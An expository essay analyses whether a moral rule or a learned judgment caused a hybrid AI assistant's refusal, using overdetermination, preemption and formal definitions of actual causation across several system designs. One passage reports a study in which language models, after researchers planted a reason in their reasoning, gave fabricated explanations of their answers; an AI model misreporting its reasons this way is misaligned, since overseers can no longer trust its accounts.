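# Overdetermination and preemption when a moral rule and learned judgment agree

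## When a rule and a learned judgment reach the same verdict

An outcome can have more than one sufficient ground through overdetermination or preemption. In a case of overdetermination, two arsonists each set a fire big enough to burn down the house. In a case of preemption, one arsonist burns it down before the other can light a fire. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over such cases because the ordinary test for a cause fails in them. The same difficulty arises in software that settles ethical questions using both a rule and a learned judgment.

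A hybrid system has a rule layer, which applies written moral rules, and a learned component, usually a neural network, which judges cases based on its training. A rule fires when a case satisfies its conditions. An arbiter then combines the outputs of the two parts into one verdict, to refuse or to permit. *Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Models for Ethical AI in Risk-Sensitive Domains* (2025) describes a similar layout as typical, with an integration layer that reconciles the network's outputs with the rules. The verdict shows which part prevailed when they disagree, but it is much harder to tell what each contributed when they agree.

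Suppose an employer asks a workplace assistant for the diagnosis behind an employee's sick leave. The assistant's rule layer includes "do not disclose health information without consent", and no consent is on file, so the rule fires. The learned component also outputs "refuse". The assistant refuses and logs the rule as the reason. An engineer then switches the rule off and sends the same request, and the assistant gives the same refusal. Did the rule cause the first refusal?

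### The refusal as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables and of equations that say how each variable's value depends on the others. Three variables are enough for a start. R is 1 if the rule fires, L is 1 if the learned component outputs "refuse", and V is 1 if the system refuses. The arbiter refuses whenever at least one part does:

V = R OR L

Factors outside the model, such as the wording of the request and the missing consent form, determine the values of R and L. In the employer's case, R, L and V all equal 1.

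The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that one reads a structural equation from right to left, as a set of statements about what would happen, one for each combination of values. Here there are four, including the statement that if the rule had fired and the learned component had returned no objection, the system would have refused. The equation supports no such statements from left to right. For example, forcing V to 0 by overriding the arbiter does not stop the rule from firing.

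An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. The rest of the model then responds to that value. Setting R to 0 makes the rule layer return no objection, while the request, the empty consent file and the learned component stay as they were.

That differs from asking how the rule could have failed to fire. Most likely, the employee would have consented, and then the learned component might have permitted disclosure too. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory started the modern debate, called this kind of reasoning backtracking and excluded it from his test for causes. If an auditor adds a consent form to the file and the assistant then discloses the diagnosis, the auditor learns very little about which part had been preventing disclosure, because both parts may respond to consent.

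Interventions also require that one equation can change while the others stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) calls this property modularity. If the learned component took the rule layer's output as an input, switching off the rule could change L too, and the model would need an arrow from R to L. In the diagnosis example, we assume that the learned component does not use the rule layer's output.

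The question about the employer's request concerns actual causation, which is whether one event caused one outcome on one occasion. General causal claims describe tendencies, and they can be true while the matching claim about a single case is doubtful. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 requests for health information without consent, and the learned component alone would let 30 through. Deleting the rule would turn those 30 refusals into disclosures, so it is true that the rule causes refusals and that the company should keep it. But the employer's request is one of the other 970, which the learned component would have refused anyway, so it is doubtful that the rule caused that refusal. A claim about a single case can also be true when the general claim is false. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole.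 Hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not tend to cause them.

### The but-for test

The traditional test for an actual cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2020 employment discrimination ruling, *Bostock v. Clayton County*, describes the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An outcome can have several such "but-for" causes. The court's example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. The crash would not have happened if either had driven properly.

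Applied to the diagnosis, the test gives this:

| Intervention | R | L | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 (refuse) |
| Set R to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (refuse) |
| Set L to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (refuse) |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (permit) |

Neither the rule's firing nor the learned judgment passes the but-for test, because the verdict changes only if both change. This results from the arbiter refusing when either part objects (V = R OR L), and has nothing to do with ethics or neural networks. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Each is a but-for cause of the fire if the forest needs both to burn, but neither is if one would be enough. Likewise, if the arbiter refused only when both parts objected (V = R AND L), each part would be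 a but-for cause of the refusal, even though the inputs and the verdict would be the same.

### Two rocks and a bottle

The but-for test fails in two situations that most people would want to distinguish. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim.

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, hard enough to break it. If the rocks hit at the same moment, this is symmetric overdetermination, in which two causes operate at once and each would have been enough alone. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle stood, this is preemption, in which one cause brings about the outcome and a backup that would otherwise have done so does not operate. The but-for test cannot distinguish the two cases, because in both the bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw.

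People judge the two cases differently. When Suzy's rock gets there first, almost everyone says that she broke the bottle and Billy did not, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a few philosophers who disagree. People agree less when the rocks land together. Lewis thought such cases drew no clear judgment and made poor tests for a theory. The but-for test implies that neither rock broke the bottle, a conclusion Mueller (2024) finds uncomfortable in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, a paper on how researchers interpret neural networks.

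Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, trace the difficulty to two ideas of causing that usually go together. Dependence means that the outcome would have differed without the cause, and production means that the cause brought the outcome about through a chain of steps. When Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw produces the shattering because her rock flies to the glass and hits it, although the shattering does not depend on her throw. Billy's chain is cut off before his rock reaches the glass. When both rocks land at once, both chains are completed.

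A model with variables only for the throws and the bottle captures none of this. Halpern points out that the equation "the bottle shatters if Suzy throws or Billy throws" is symmetric between the children and has the same form as the equation for the forest fire. To represent Suzy's priority, the model needs variables for whose rock hits, and an equation under which Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. Formal definitions of cause then use these added variables. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the standard repair, in which Suzy's throw counts as a but-for cause once one holds fixed that Billy's rock did not hit.

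V = R OR L also fails to distinguish overdetermination from preemption. It holds for an assistant that runs both the rules and the network on every request and refuses if either returns a verdict against the request. If L stands for what the network would output if it ran, the formula also holds for an assistant that checks the rules first and, if one fires, refuses without running the network. The employer sees the same refusal from both assistants, and the four rows of the table are the same. But the first assistant resembles the case where the rocks land together, while the second, when it stops at a rule, resembles the case where Suzy's rock hits first.

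### Two inferences that do not follow

The engineer who switched off the rule and saw no change would be wrong to conclude that the rule did nothing. By the same reasoning, the learned component did nothing either, since switching it off alone also leaves the refusal in place. The refusal would then have no cause in the system, even though switching off both parts makes it disappear.

Mueller makes this complaint about a family of methods for studying neural networks. Researchers disable one part and discard it if the output doesn't change, so they systematically miss causes that have a duplicate. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, find the same gap in counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have altered a decision. These explanations rely on the but-for test, so they miss both overdetermination and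 preemption. The diagnosis example is, if anything, a harder case than most networks, because it combines two yes-or-no outputs with an OR, and when both are yes, removing one changes nothing. Mueller notes that duplicate parts of a network often add to each other's effect, so removing one still measurably changes the output.

The engineer's experiment showed that this refusal did not depend on the rule, given everything else as it was. That is what matters to somebody deciding whether the employee's privacy was safe on that one occasion without the rule. But the experiment doesn't show whether the rule and the network together produced the refusal, the rule produced it with the network as a backup, or the network produced it with the rule as a backup.

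The opposite mistake is to see the rule in the log and conclude that it decided the case. Some logged reasons are false. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted a reason in a language model's reasoning, such as a worry about how pseudoscience uses Einstein's name, and then asked the model why its answer had left out the expected name. One category of reply is the fabricated explanation, a specific causal story that contradicts the planted reason. A log entry written by the rule layer itself is better evidence than a model's prose because it can be a direct record that the rule fired, but it doesn't show that the rule decided the case.

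*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies explanations of denied requests and shows that a true explanation can leave out another sufficient reason for the denial. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars admission. A language model produces an explanation that cites only the assets. The explanation is true because the asset rule did apply, but when the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it is denied because of the home.

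Arunkumar V collected 17,859 explanations from 20 language models, each naming at least one complete and correct reason for a denial that had several. In 37 percent of them, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the decision. For the smaller open models, Arunkumar V also measured how well the truth of the cited reason predicted whether acting on the explanation could reverse the denial, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for denials with a single reason and 0.49 for denials with several.

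The seven systems in that study contain only written rules, but the same reasoning applies to a learned component that can refuse by itself. Arunkumar V shows that fixing one reason for a denial can reverse it exactly when that reason shares some changeable fact with every other reason. Suppose the employer reads the log and obtains the employee's consent, so the rule no longer applies. If the learned component was also reacting to the lack of consent, the assistant may now disclose the diagnosis. If it was reacting to the power an employer has over an employee, the assistant will still refuse, because the reason in the log was true but addressing it didn't remove the other one.

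### What "the principle" refers to

People arguing over such a case often say the assistant refused "because of the principle". This phrase has at least three meanings, and each requires different evidence.

"The moral rule" may mean the abstract principle that nobody should pass on a person's health information without consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives events, facts and the values of variables as the usual candidates for causes. An abstract principle does not happen at any time, and no engineer can switch it off. If it plays a causal role, it most obviously does so through people who accept it, such as whoever wrote the rule and perhaps those who prepared the training data.

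"The principle" may also mean the installed rule, which consists of the text in the rule layer and the code that checks it. This rule is a standing condition, present however many cases arise, and it is what the engineer deletes. The claim about the 30 prevented disclosures is about the installed rule.

Or it may mean the rule's firing on this request, R = 1. Woydt and colleagues state the general point that a variable alone is never a cause, only its taking a particular value. One can give the installed rule a variable of its own, I, and write

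R = I AND (the request seeks health information) AND (there is no consent)

and the difference is then easy to see. When the employer asks what time a meeting starts, I is 1 and R is 0: the rule is in place and idle. When the employer asks for the diagnosis, both are 1, and setting either to 0 leaves the refusal standing. So a company that says its privacy principle prevents disclosures and an auditor who says the principle made no difference to this refusal may both be right, because one is talking about I over many requests and the other about R in a single case.

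In a single case, an event can count as a cause in one model and not in a closely related one. Halpern and Judea Pearl accept this in *Causes and Explanations*, the paper behind much of the current work, and regard it as a strength because it turns the dispute into one about which model better represents the situation. Engineers can often inspect an assistant's mechanism and run the case again, which they can't do with a broken bottle. Given that R, L and V were all 1, and that neither part passes the but-for test, which further facts about the assistant would make it true that the rule's firing caused the refusal, and what experiment would reveal them?

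## How the two parts are joined, and the causal structure each design gives

Engineers can join a rule layer to a learned component in at least five ways. All five can be set up to satisfy V = R OR L, meaning that the system refuses if either part calls for refusal, so all five give the same four-row table of interventions. They differ in which part runs first, whether one part's output reaches the other, and whether both outputs reach the verdict. When both parts call for refusal, these differences determine whether the refusal is overdetermined, like two rocks landing together, or whether one part preempts the other, like Suzy's rock landing first.

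Throughout, L is the learned component's own judgment, the one it would give without any influence from the rule.

### A parallel vote

Both parts receive the request, and neither receives the other's output. The arbiter waits for both and refuses if either one is a refusal:

V = R OR L

When R and L are both 1, two complete chains lead to the refusal, so this is symmetric overdetermination.

Permissions work differently, because the assistant permits only when both parts are silent:

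NOT V = (NOT R) AND (NOT L)

When the employer asks what time a meeting starts, R and L are both 0 and the assistant answers. Setting either to 1 would turn the answer into a refusal. The answer therefore has two but-for causes, R being 0 and L being 0, while the refusal to disclose the diagnosis has none. With ten independent checks, an answer depends on each of the ten, and a refusal depends on a given check only if the other nine are 0.

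An engineer who tests by switching off the rule will miss this dependence, because R was already 0 for the meeting question and stays at 0. To see it, the engineer would have to force the rule to fire. The answer depends on the rule not having fired (R = 0), but not on the company having installed it (I = 1).

The asymmetry comes from the OR, and an AND would reverse it.

Small engineering choices can turn a parallel vote into something else. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, a tool that screens requests to language models, runs several checks at once, so that the wait is as long as the slowest check and not the sum of them all. But when one check blocks a request, the tool cancels the checks still running. Suppose an assistant treated its rule and its network this way, and let F be 1 if the rule check finishes first. The rule's block takes effect when

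R AND (F OR NOT L)

and the network's block takes effect when

L AND (NOT F OR NOT R)

If R and L are both 1, only the faster block takes effect, which is preemption. Checking a written rule is usually much faster than running a network, so the rule's block would normally come first, though a delay on one server could reverse the order for a single request.

The equations also assume that neither check interferes with the other. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*, the documentation for a toolkit that puts checks around language models, recommends running checks in parallel when they share no state. It warns that if a check alters the request, the results can depend on order and timing.

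### A guard after the choice

In this design the learned component proposes an action, and a guard checks it against the rules and intervenes only if it finds a violation. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, researchers call such a guard a post-shield. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) defines a post-shield as one that lets the agent's chosen action through if it is safe and otherwise selects a safe default to replace it. Dargasz also describes a moral version, the "normative supervisor" of Emery Neufeld and colleagues, which uses a theorem prover to check actions against obligations derived from a fixed set of moral rules.

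The model needs one more variable, G, which is 1 when the guard overrides the proposal:

G = R AND NOT L

V = L OR G

Substituting the first equation into the second gives V = R OR L again. But when R and L are both 1, G is 0, so the guard leaves the learned component's proposed refusal unchanged. The learned judgment therefore preempts the rule, which serves as a backup. If L were 0, G would be 1 and the guard would refuse instead.

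An assistant that records R will list the privacy rule next to this refusal because the request met the rule's conditions, whereas one that records G will list nothing because the guard never acted. Both logs are accurate, but a reader can tell that the rule was a backup only from the log of G.

### A filter before the choice

Here the rule layer goes first. It removes the forbidden options, and the learned component chooses from what remains. Let M be 1 if disclosure is still on the menu:

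M = NOT R

V = (NOT M) OR L

This design also reduces to V = R OR L. When R is 1, refusal is the only option left, and the learned component must return it whatever its own judgment would have been. So when both parts favor refusal, the rule causes the refusal and the learned judgment is the backup, the reverse of the guard. L then describes what the learned component would have chosen if it had been given both options. Deleting the rule also changes the learned component's input, which it does not do in the parallel vote.

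The same rule can be used as a filter or as a guard. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) compute one set of permitted actions and derive both kinds of shield from it. The filter, or pre-shield, keeps only the agent's actions that are in the set. The guard leaves a proposed action alone if it is in the set and otherwise offers the set's members as replacements. Cano and colleagues treat the two as the same when computing a shield, but a refusal has opposite explanations under the two designs. An auditor who knows exactly what a rule permits therefore still doesn't know whether the rule or the learned judgment caused the refusal.

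With more than two options, the verdicts can also differ. Suppose the assistant can also offer to ask the employee for consent, and the learned component ranks disclosure first, asking second and refusing third. If a filter removes disclosure, the assistant offers to ask, but if a guard whose default is refusal blocks disclosure, the assistant refuses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a guard that receives the agent's whole ranking and takes the first permitted action on it. With that guard, the assistant would offer to ask, as it does with the filter.

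The claim that a filter decides the outcome is also weaker when the filter permits more options. If the rule forbids disclosure but permits both asking and refusing, it guarantees that the assistant will not disclose, but the learned component selects between asking and refusing. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) gives an example in which the same outcome can arise both ways. A content moderation system must decide whether to censor a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. If historical preservation matters most, leaving the post up is the only permissible option, so the filter determines the outcome. Alternatively, censoring might score 3 "moral points" and leaving the post up 4, with a rule that permits any option scoring above zero. Both options then pass the filter, and the post stays up because that option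 scores higher.

### Fixed priority

A fixed-priority system uses the rule's answer whenever the rule gives one and the learned component's answer otherwise. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) builds a classifier this way, with one set of rules for "yes", another for "no", and an opaque model for the cases that neither covers. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) gives the order: return 1 if a positive rule covers the case, 0 if a negative rule does, and otherwise the opaque model's answer. The rules in both papers are statistical rules found in data, not moral ones, but a written privacy rule could take the same place.

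For the workplace assistant, let Q be 1 when a permitting rule fires, such as "disclose if the employee has consented":

V = R OR (L AND NOT Q)

When R and L are both 1, the rule's answer becomes the verdict. If the system stops there and never runs the network, this is preemption. If the system runs both parts to completion and then discards the network's output, this is trumping. The rule then determines the verdict only because it has priority.

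In a system with no permitting rules, Q is always 0, so the equation reduces to V = R OR L. Adding permitting rules removes the asymmetry between refusals and permissions. Suppose the employee has consented, so that Q is 1 and R is 0, and the network would also have permitted disclosure, so that L is 0. If Q is set to 0, disclosure is still permitted because L is 0. If L is set to 1 instead, disclosure is still permitted because the rule takes priority. Neither part is therefore a but-for cause of the permission, just as neither was of the refusal.

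### A weighted sum

The last design gives each part a weight and refuses when the total exceeds a threshold. With weights of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5:

V = 1 if 0.6R + 0.6L > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Both parts run on every request, and the arbiter adds their outputs. The table also shows what would happen if the engineers raised the threshold to 1.0.

| R | L | Total | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.0 |
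|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | refuse | permit |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | refuse | permit |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | permit | permit |

With a threshold of 0.5, the sum behaves like an OR, and the refusal of the diagnosis is symmetrically overdetermined. With a threshold of 1.0, it behaves like an AND, and each part is a but-for cause. Even at 0.5, removing the rule lowers the total from 1.2 to 0.6, so an engineer who records the total will see an effect even though the verdict stays the same.

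Learned components often return a score instead of a yes or no, so the learned component can favor refusal without being able to produce one by itself. Let L be any number from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the learned component can produce a refusal by itself only if 0.6L is more than 0.5, which requires a score above about 0.83. Suppose it returns 0.7. This score favors refusal but adds only 0.42 to the total. With the rule, the total is 1.02 and the assistant refuses. Without the rule, the total is 0.42 and the assistant discloses the diagnosis. The rule is now a but-for cause of the refusal and the learned judgment is not. Although both parts favor refusal, the outcome is not overdetermined, because overdetermination requires each part to be strong enough to produce the refusal alone.

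### GRACE: one rule, two routes

Actual systems can mix these designs. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, puts its rules both before and after the learned component's choice. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose it as a structure to put around almost any AI agent. It has three modules, which run in this order:

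permitted types = Moral Module (situation)

proposal = Decision-Making Module (permitted types, situation)

action = Guard (proposal, permitted types, situation)

The Moral Module applies explicit rules that link facts to types of action, with priorities that settle some conflicts between rules. The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, which picks a concrete action. The Guard blocks an action that fits no permitted type, and it may then make the agent choose again or propose an alternative. The Decision-Making Module and the Guard both receive the permitted types, so a rule can affect the action both when the agent chooses it and when the Guard checks it. Jahn and colleagues include the check because the agent is often partly neural, which makes it hard to guarantee that it will pick a permitted type of action.

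Their running example is a hypothetical therapy assistant with a rule protecting private information, including health conditions and the patient's location. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The privacy rule covers the location, so the assistant can't report the danger effectively and does nothing. After a human overseer objects, the Moral Module gains a rule about reporting foreseeable harm, which takes priority over the privacy rule. Later the patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. Another rule favors following patients' wishes, and neither it nor the reporting rule has priority over the other. The Moral Module therefore permits both courses, and the agent chooses between them. If it chooses to call for help, the Guard can still reject a call to a non-emergency number. The extent to which the rules determine the assistant's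 action therefore varies between messages within the same system.

Now put the employer's request to an assistant built this way. Let C be 1 if the agent proposes a refusal, and let H be 1 if the agent follows the permitted types it receives. A simple model is:

C = L OR (R AND H)

G = R AND NOT C

V = C OR G

When R, L and H are all 1, the agent proposes a refusal and the Guard has nothing to do, as in the plain guard design. But the rule may already have helped to produce that proposal, alongside the agent's own judgment. Whether the rule and the judgment overdetermine the proposal or one preempts the other depends on how the network uses the permitted types, which the equations don't specify.

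The two routes can also hide the rule's influence when the learned judgment disagrees with it. Suppose L is 0, so the agent would have disclosed the diagnosis on its own, but it follows the permitted types and proposes a refusal. If an engineer disables the Guard, the refusal stays. If the engineer instead leaves the Guard on and withholds the permitted types from the agent, the agent proposes disclosure and the Guard blocks it. Because each route backs up the other, only deleting the rule from the Moral Module, which feeds both, shows that the refusal depended on the rule.

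### Delphi's hybrid version

The hybrid version of Delphi is closer to the weighted sum. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi, a neural network, on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, mostly from educated, white Americans. Its answers matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8 percent of unseen examples, but it made mistakes that people rarely make, especially on unusual queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". The hybrid version adds explicit reasoning to catch these mistakes.

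Given a description of an event, the hybrid system paraphrases it and splits the event into its parts. Delphi judges the original wording, the paraphrases and the parts. Symbolic rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", supply further judgments. Applying these rules still depends partly on learning, because a second neural network, COMET, generates the common-sense inferences the system uses to work out whether a principle is relevant.

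Every judgment becomes a node in a graph, marked positive, neutral or negative, and an edge connects two nodes that contradict each other logically. The system then chooses which nodes to keep by solving a maximum satisfiability problem, or MAX-SAT. It sets x_i to 1 if it keeps node i and maximizes

Σ w_i x_i + Σ x_ij, where x_ij ≤ 2 − x_i − x_j

The second sum adds a point for each edge unless the system keeps both of the nodes it connects. Delphi's judgments on the original event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its judgments on parts of the event and the symbolic rules' judgments have a weight of 1. Keeping a node therefore adds its weight to the total and loses one point for each kept node it contradicts. A rule's node is worth dropping if it contradicts at least two kept nodes, but a paraphrase's node must contradict at least four. The final verdict is a majority vote among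 the kept nodes.

In a voting design, no part has priority, and all the judgments exist before the system combines them. If the learned nodes and the rule nodes agree, and each group's votes would be enough to decide the verdict alone, the verdict is overdetermined.

One published example appears to fit. In the graph for "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's judgment is neutral on the exact wording, negative on two paraphrases and on "mass genocide", and positive on "achieve a greater good". The rule nodes are all negative, and so is the final verdict. Without the rule nodes, each paraphrase node has a weight of 3 and could contradict at most the two learned nodes that aren't negative, so both paraphrase nodes survive and "negative" still gets the most votes. If the learned nodes are deleted instead, only negative nodes remain.

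Yet the original Delphi, asked only about the exact wording, gives the neutral answer. An engineer who compared the hybrid with the original might credit the moral principles for the changed verdict, even though the paraphrases were enough to change it. The team's code release, *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, describes the symbolic reasoning as optional, but switching it all off removes more than the moral rules.

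The published test results have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues collected strongly charged queries that were difficult for Delphi, and used the majority view of five annotators as the correct answer. The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7 percent higher than Delphi's on these queries and 2.0 percent lower on a sample of ordinary test cases. This is decent evidence that the added reasoning helps with hard queries but slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary ones. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from Gert's principles, because the hybrid also adds the paraphrases, the separate judgments on parts of an event and the consistency step.

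### How often the two parts agree

How often a verdict has two sufficient grounds depends partly on how often the rule and the learned judgment agree, and nobody appears to have published that rate for a moral hybrid system. Jiang and colleagues report accuracies but not how often rule nodes and learned nodes agree. GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, and a fuller evaluation is planned to cover its performance, reliability and the quality of its justifications. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different rate, for a system that settles moral disputes from a Reddit forum with a weighted form of MAX-SAT. The system's verdicts differ from popularity-based labels 62 percent of the time. That figure compares the system's output with popular opinion, so it doesn't measure how often a written rule and a learned judgment agree.

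The rate would be easy to collect in some designs and awkward in others. A parallel vote that waits for both parts can record R and L for every request. A guard can supply the rate for the cases its rule covers, since any proposal it leaves unchanged already complied with the rule. A fixed-priority system that skips the network once a rule fires has no record of L for the requests the rule settled, which are the ones that matter here, so its operators would have to run the network on them separately.

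## Two sufficient causes at once: what the definitions of cause say

In the parallel vote, V = R OR L. R and L both equal 1 in the refusal to disclose the diagnosis, so neither is a but-for cause of it. Several definitions of actual cause are meant to improve on the but-for test. Under most of them, the rule's firing caused the refusal, but under one influential definition it was only part of a cause.

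### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for question but allow one to ask it under altered circumstances. They published a definition in 2001 and a corrected one in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. In every version, the candidate can be the value of one variable or of several together. It is an actual cause of an outcome, relative to a model, if it meets three conditions:

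- AC1: the candidate and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: the outcome depends on the candidate, in a sense that differs between versions.
- AC3: no smaller part of the candidate meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, as Halpern and Pearl point out in *Causes and Explanations*, lighting a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire whenever lighting the match caused it.

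In the 2001 version, AC2 has two halves. One first divides the model's variables into a group Z, which contains the candidate, and a group W, which serves as the witness. Then:

- (a) Some other value of the candidate, together with some values for W, must make the outcome disappear.
- (b) If the candidate keeps its actual value while W takes those new values, the outcome must still happen, even if one resets any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

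The first half applies the but-for test under a supposition about W. The second half requires that the candidate can still bring about the outcome under that supposition.

The rule's firing, R = 1, is an actual cause of the refusal because it meets all three conditions. AC1 holds because R and V are both 1. AC2(a) holds with L as the witness, set to 0, because setting R to 0 as well gives V = 0 OR 0 = 0, so there is no refusal. AC2(b) holds because returning R to 1 while L stays at 0 gives V = 1 OR 0 = 1. AC3 holds because the candidate is a single event. By the same steps, the network's judgment is also an actual cause. The pair "R = 1 and L = 1" is not a cause, because each member is already a cause by itself and AC3 excludes anything larger.

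The 2005 version strengthens (b) in response to an example from Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots another gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. If B had shot and C had not, the prisoner's death would have depended on A's loading, so the 2001 definition counts A as a cause even though C's bullet killed the prisoner. The 2005 version requires (b) to hold also when only some of the changes to W are made. If C doesn't shoot and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A is not a cause. The refusal has only one witness variable, L, so the two versions agree about it.

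They would also agree if the arbiter counted objections before deciding. *Causes and Explanations* includes a vote in which either of two voters can pass a measure alone, and a machine adds up the votes. If the second voter had voted against, the total would have been 1 instead of 2, but the measure would still have passed, and (b) concerns only whether it passes. If (b) also required the total to stay at 2, neither vote would be a cause.

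In 2015, Halpern replaced both halves of AC2 with the single requirement that the outcome disappear when the candidate takes another value while the witness keeps its actual values. The second half becomes unnecessary because leaving both the candidate and the witness at their actual values reproduces what happened. L was actually 1, so setting R to 0 gives V = 0 OR 1 = 1 whether L is held at 1 or left out of the witness, and R = 1 fails. L = 1 fails for the same reason. The pair passes, because setting both to 0 gives V = 0 and neither member passes alone. Halpern calls each member "part of a cause", so the rule's firing is part of a cause of the refusal.

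### Necessary for a sufficient set

Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and was sufficient for the result, but would not have been sufficient without it. The test belongs to an older tradition that includes John Stuart Mill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), Mill identified the cause of an event with the whole collection of conditions that, by a law of nature, are sufficient for it. Wright's test counts individual members of such a collection as causes.

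In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) states the test using structural equations. A set of actual values is sufficient for V = 1 if the equation for V gives 1 whatever values the other variables take. A condition is a direct NESS cause if some set is sufficient with it and insufficient without it. More distant causes are connected to the outcome by a chain of direct ones, but here the chain has only one step.

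Beckers reads an equation like V = R OR L as two causal laws, "if R, then V" and "if L, then V". The set containing only R = 1 is sufficient, because the assistant then refuses whatever the network returns. Removing R = 1 leaves the empty set, which is insufficient, because the assistant would permit disclosure if neither part objected. So the rule's firing is a NESS cause, and by the same reasoning so is the network's judgment. The test requires only one sufficient set for which R = 1 is necessary, so R = 1 passes even though the larger set {R = 1, L = 1} would remain sufficient without it. Wright calls this kind of necessity "weak" and reserves "strong necessity" for passing the but-for test.

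The test also covers grounds that would not be enough alone. Wikisum's *Wright*, a set of student notes on Wright's 1985 article, describes seven defendants who each discharge one unit of pollution when five units are enough to cause the injury. Each unit is a cause because it is necessary to make a set of five sufficient. Similarly, if an arbiter refused whenever at least five of seven checks objected, and all seven did, each objection would be a NESS cause of the refusal. Under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, any three objections would together be a cause, because three would have to be withdrawn to change the verdict. Each objection would therefore be part of a cause.

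*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) helps explain why NESS and the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions agree. It gives a definition modeled on Wright's test and conditions under which that definition matches the Halpern–Pearl definition. Those conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered. Beckers argues that this version misrepresents Wright's test because it misses some ordinary but-for causes, but that dispute doesn't affect the refusal case.

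Beckers then adds a counterfactual condition to NESS. The candidate must be a NESS cause along some path, and some alternative value must fail to be a NESS cause of the same outcome along that path or any part of it. If the rule doesn't fire (R = 0), the assistant still refuses, but R = 0 doesn't help produce the refusal, because the set {R = 0, L = 1} is sufficient and L = 1 is sufficient without R = 0. The rule's firing therefore passes, as does the network's judgment. This test requires that the rule not firing wouldn't have produced the refusal in the same way, whereas the but-for test requires that the assistant wouldn't have refused if the rule hadn't fired.

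### Removing the outcome

Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, start by removing information. They keep the equations, discard facts until the model no longer settles whether the outcome occurred, and then check whether putting the candidate back settles it. In their preliminary analysis, a candidate is a cause if:

- The candidate and the outcome both happened.
- Some selection of the actual facts leaves the outcome open, but setting the candidate to its actual value guarantees the outcome, and still does if one also fixes any other variables at their actual values.

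Their final analysis adds a third condition, under which no such selection may allow the candidate's absence to guarantee the outcome too.

For the refusal, we have to discard L = 1, R = 1 and V = 1, because each is enough to infer V = 1. Only the equation remains, and it allows either a refusal or a permission. Setting R to 1 now guarantees a refusal, and adding back L = 1 doesn't undo that. Setting R to 0 guarantees neither outcome, because L is unknown. The rule's firing therefore meets all three conditions and is a cause, as is the network's judgment.

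Andreas and Günther also count the pair as a cause, because each member alone guarantees the refusal and so do both together. In their example, two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same time, and either bullet alone would be fatal. They consider each shot a cause of death and see nothing wrong with also calling the two shots together a cause.

The table gives the verdicts on the refusal. It includes productive actual causation, Lee and Bareinboim's proposed definition, under which each part is also a cause.

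| Definition | R = 1 | L = 1 | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | not a cause | not a cause | passes, if one tests pairs |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | cause | cause | not a cause (AC3) |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | part of a cause | part of a cause | cause |
| NESS | cause | cause | covers single conditions only |
| Counterfactual NESS | cause | cause | covers single conditions only |
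| Andreas–Günther analysis | cause | cause | cause |
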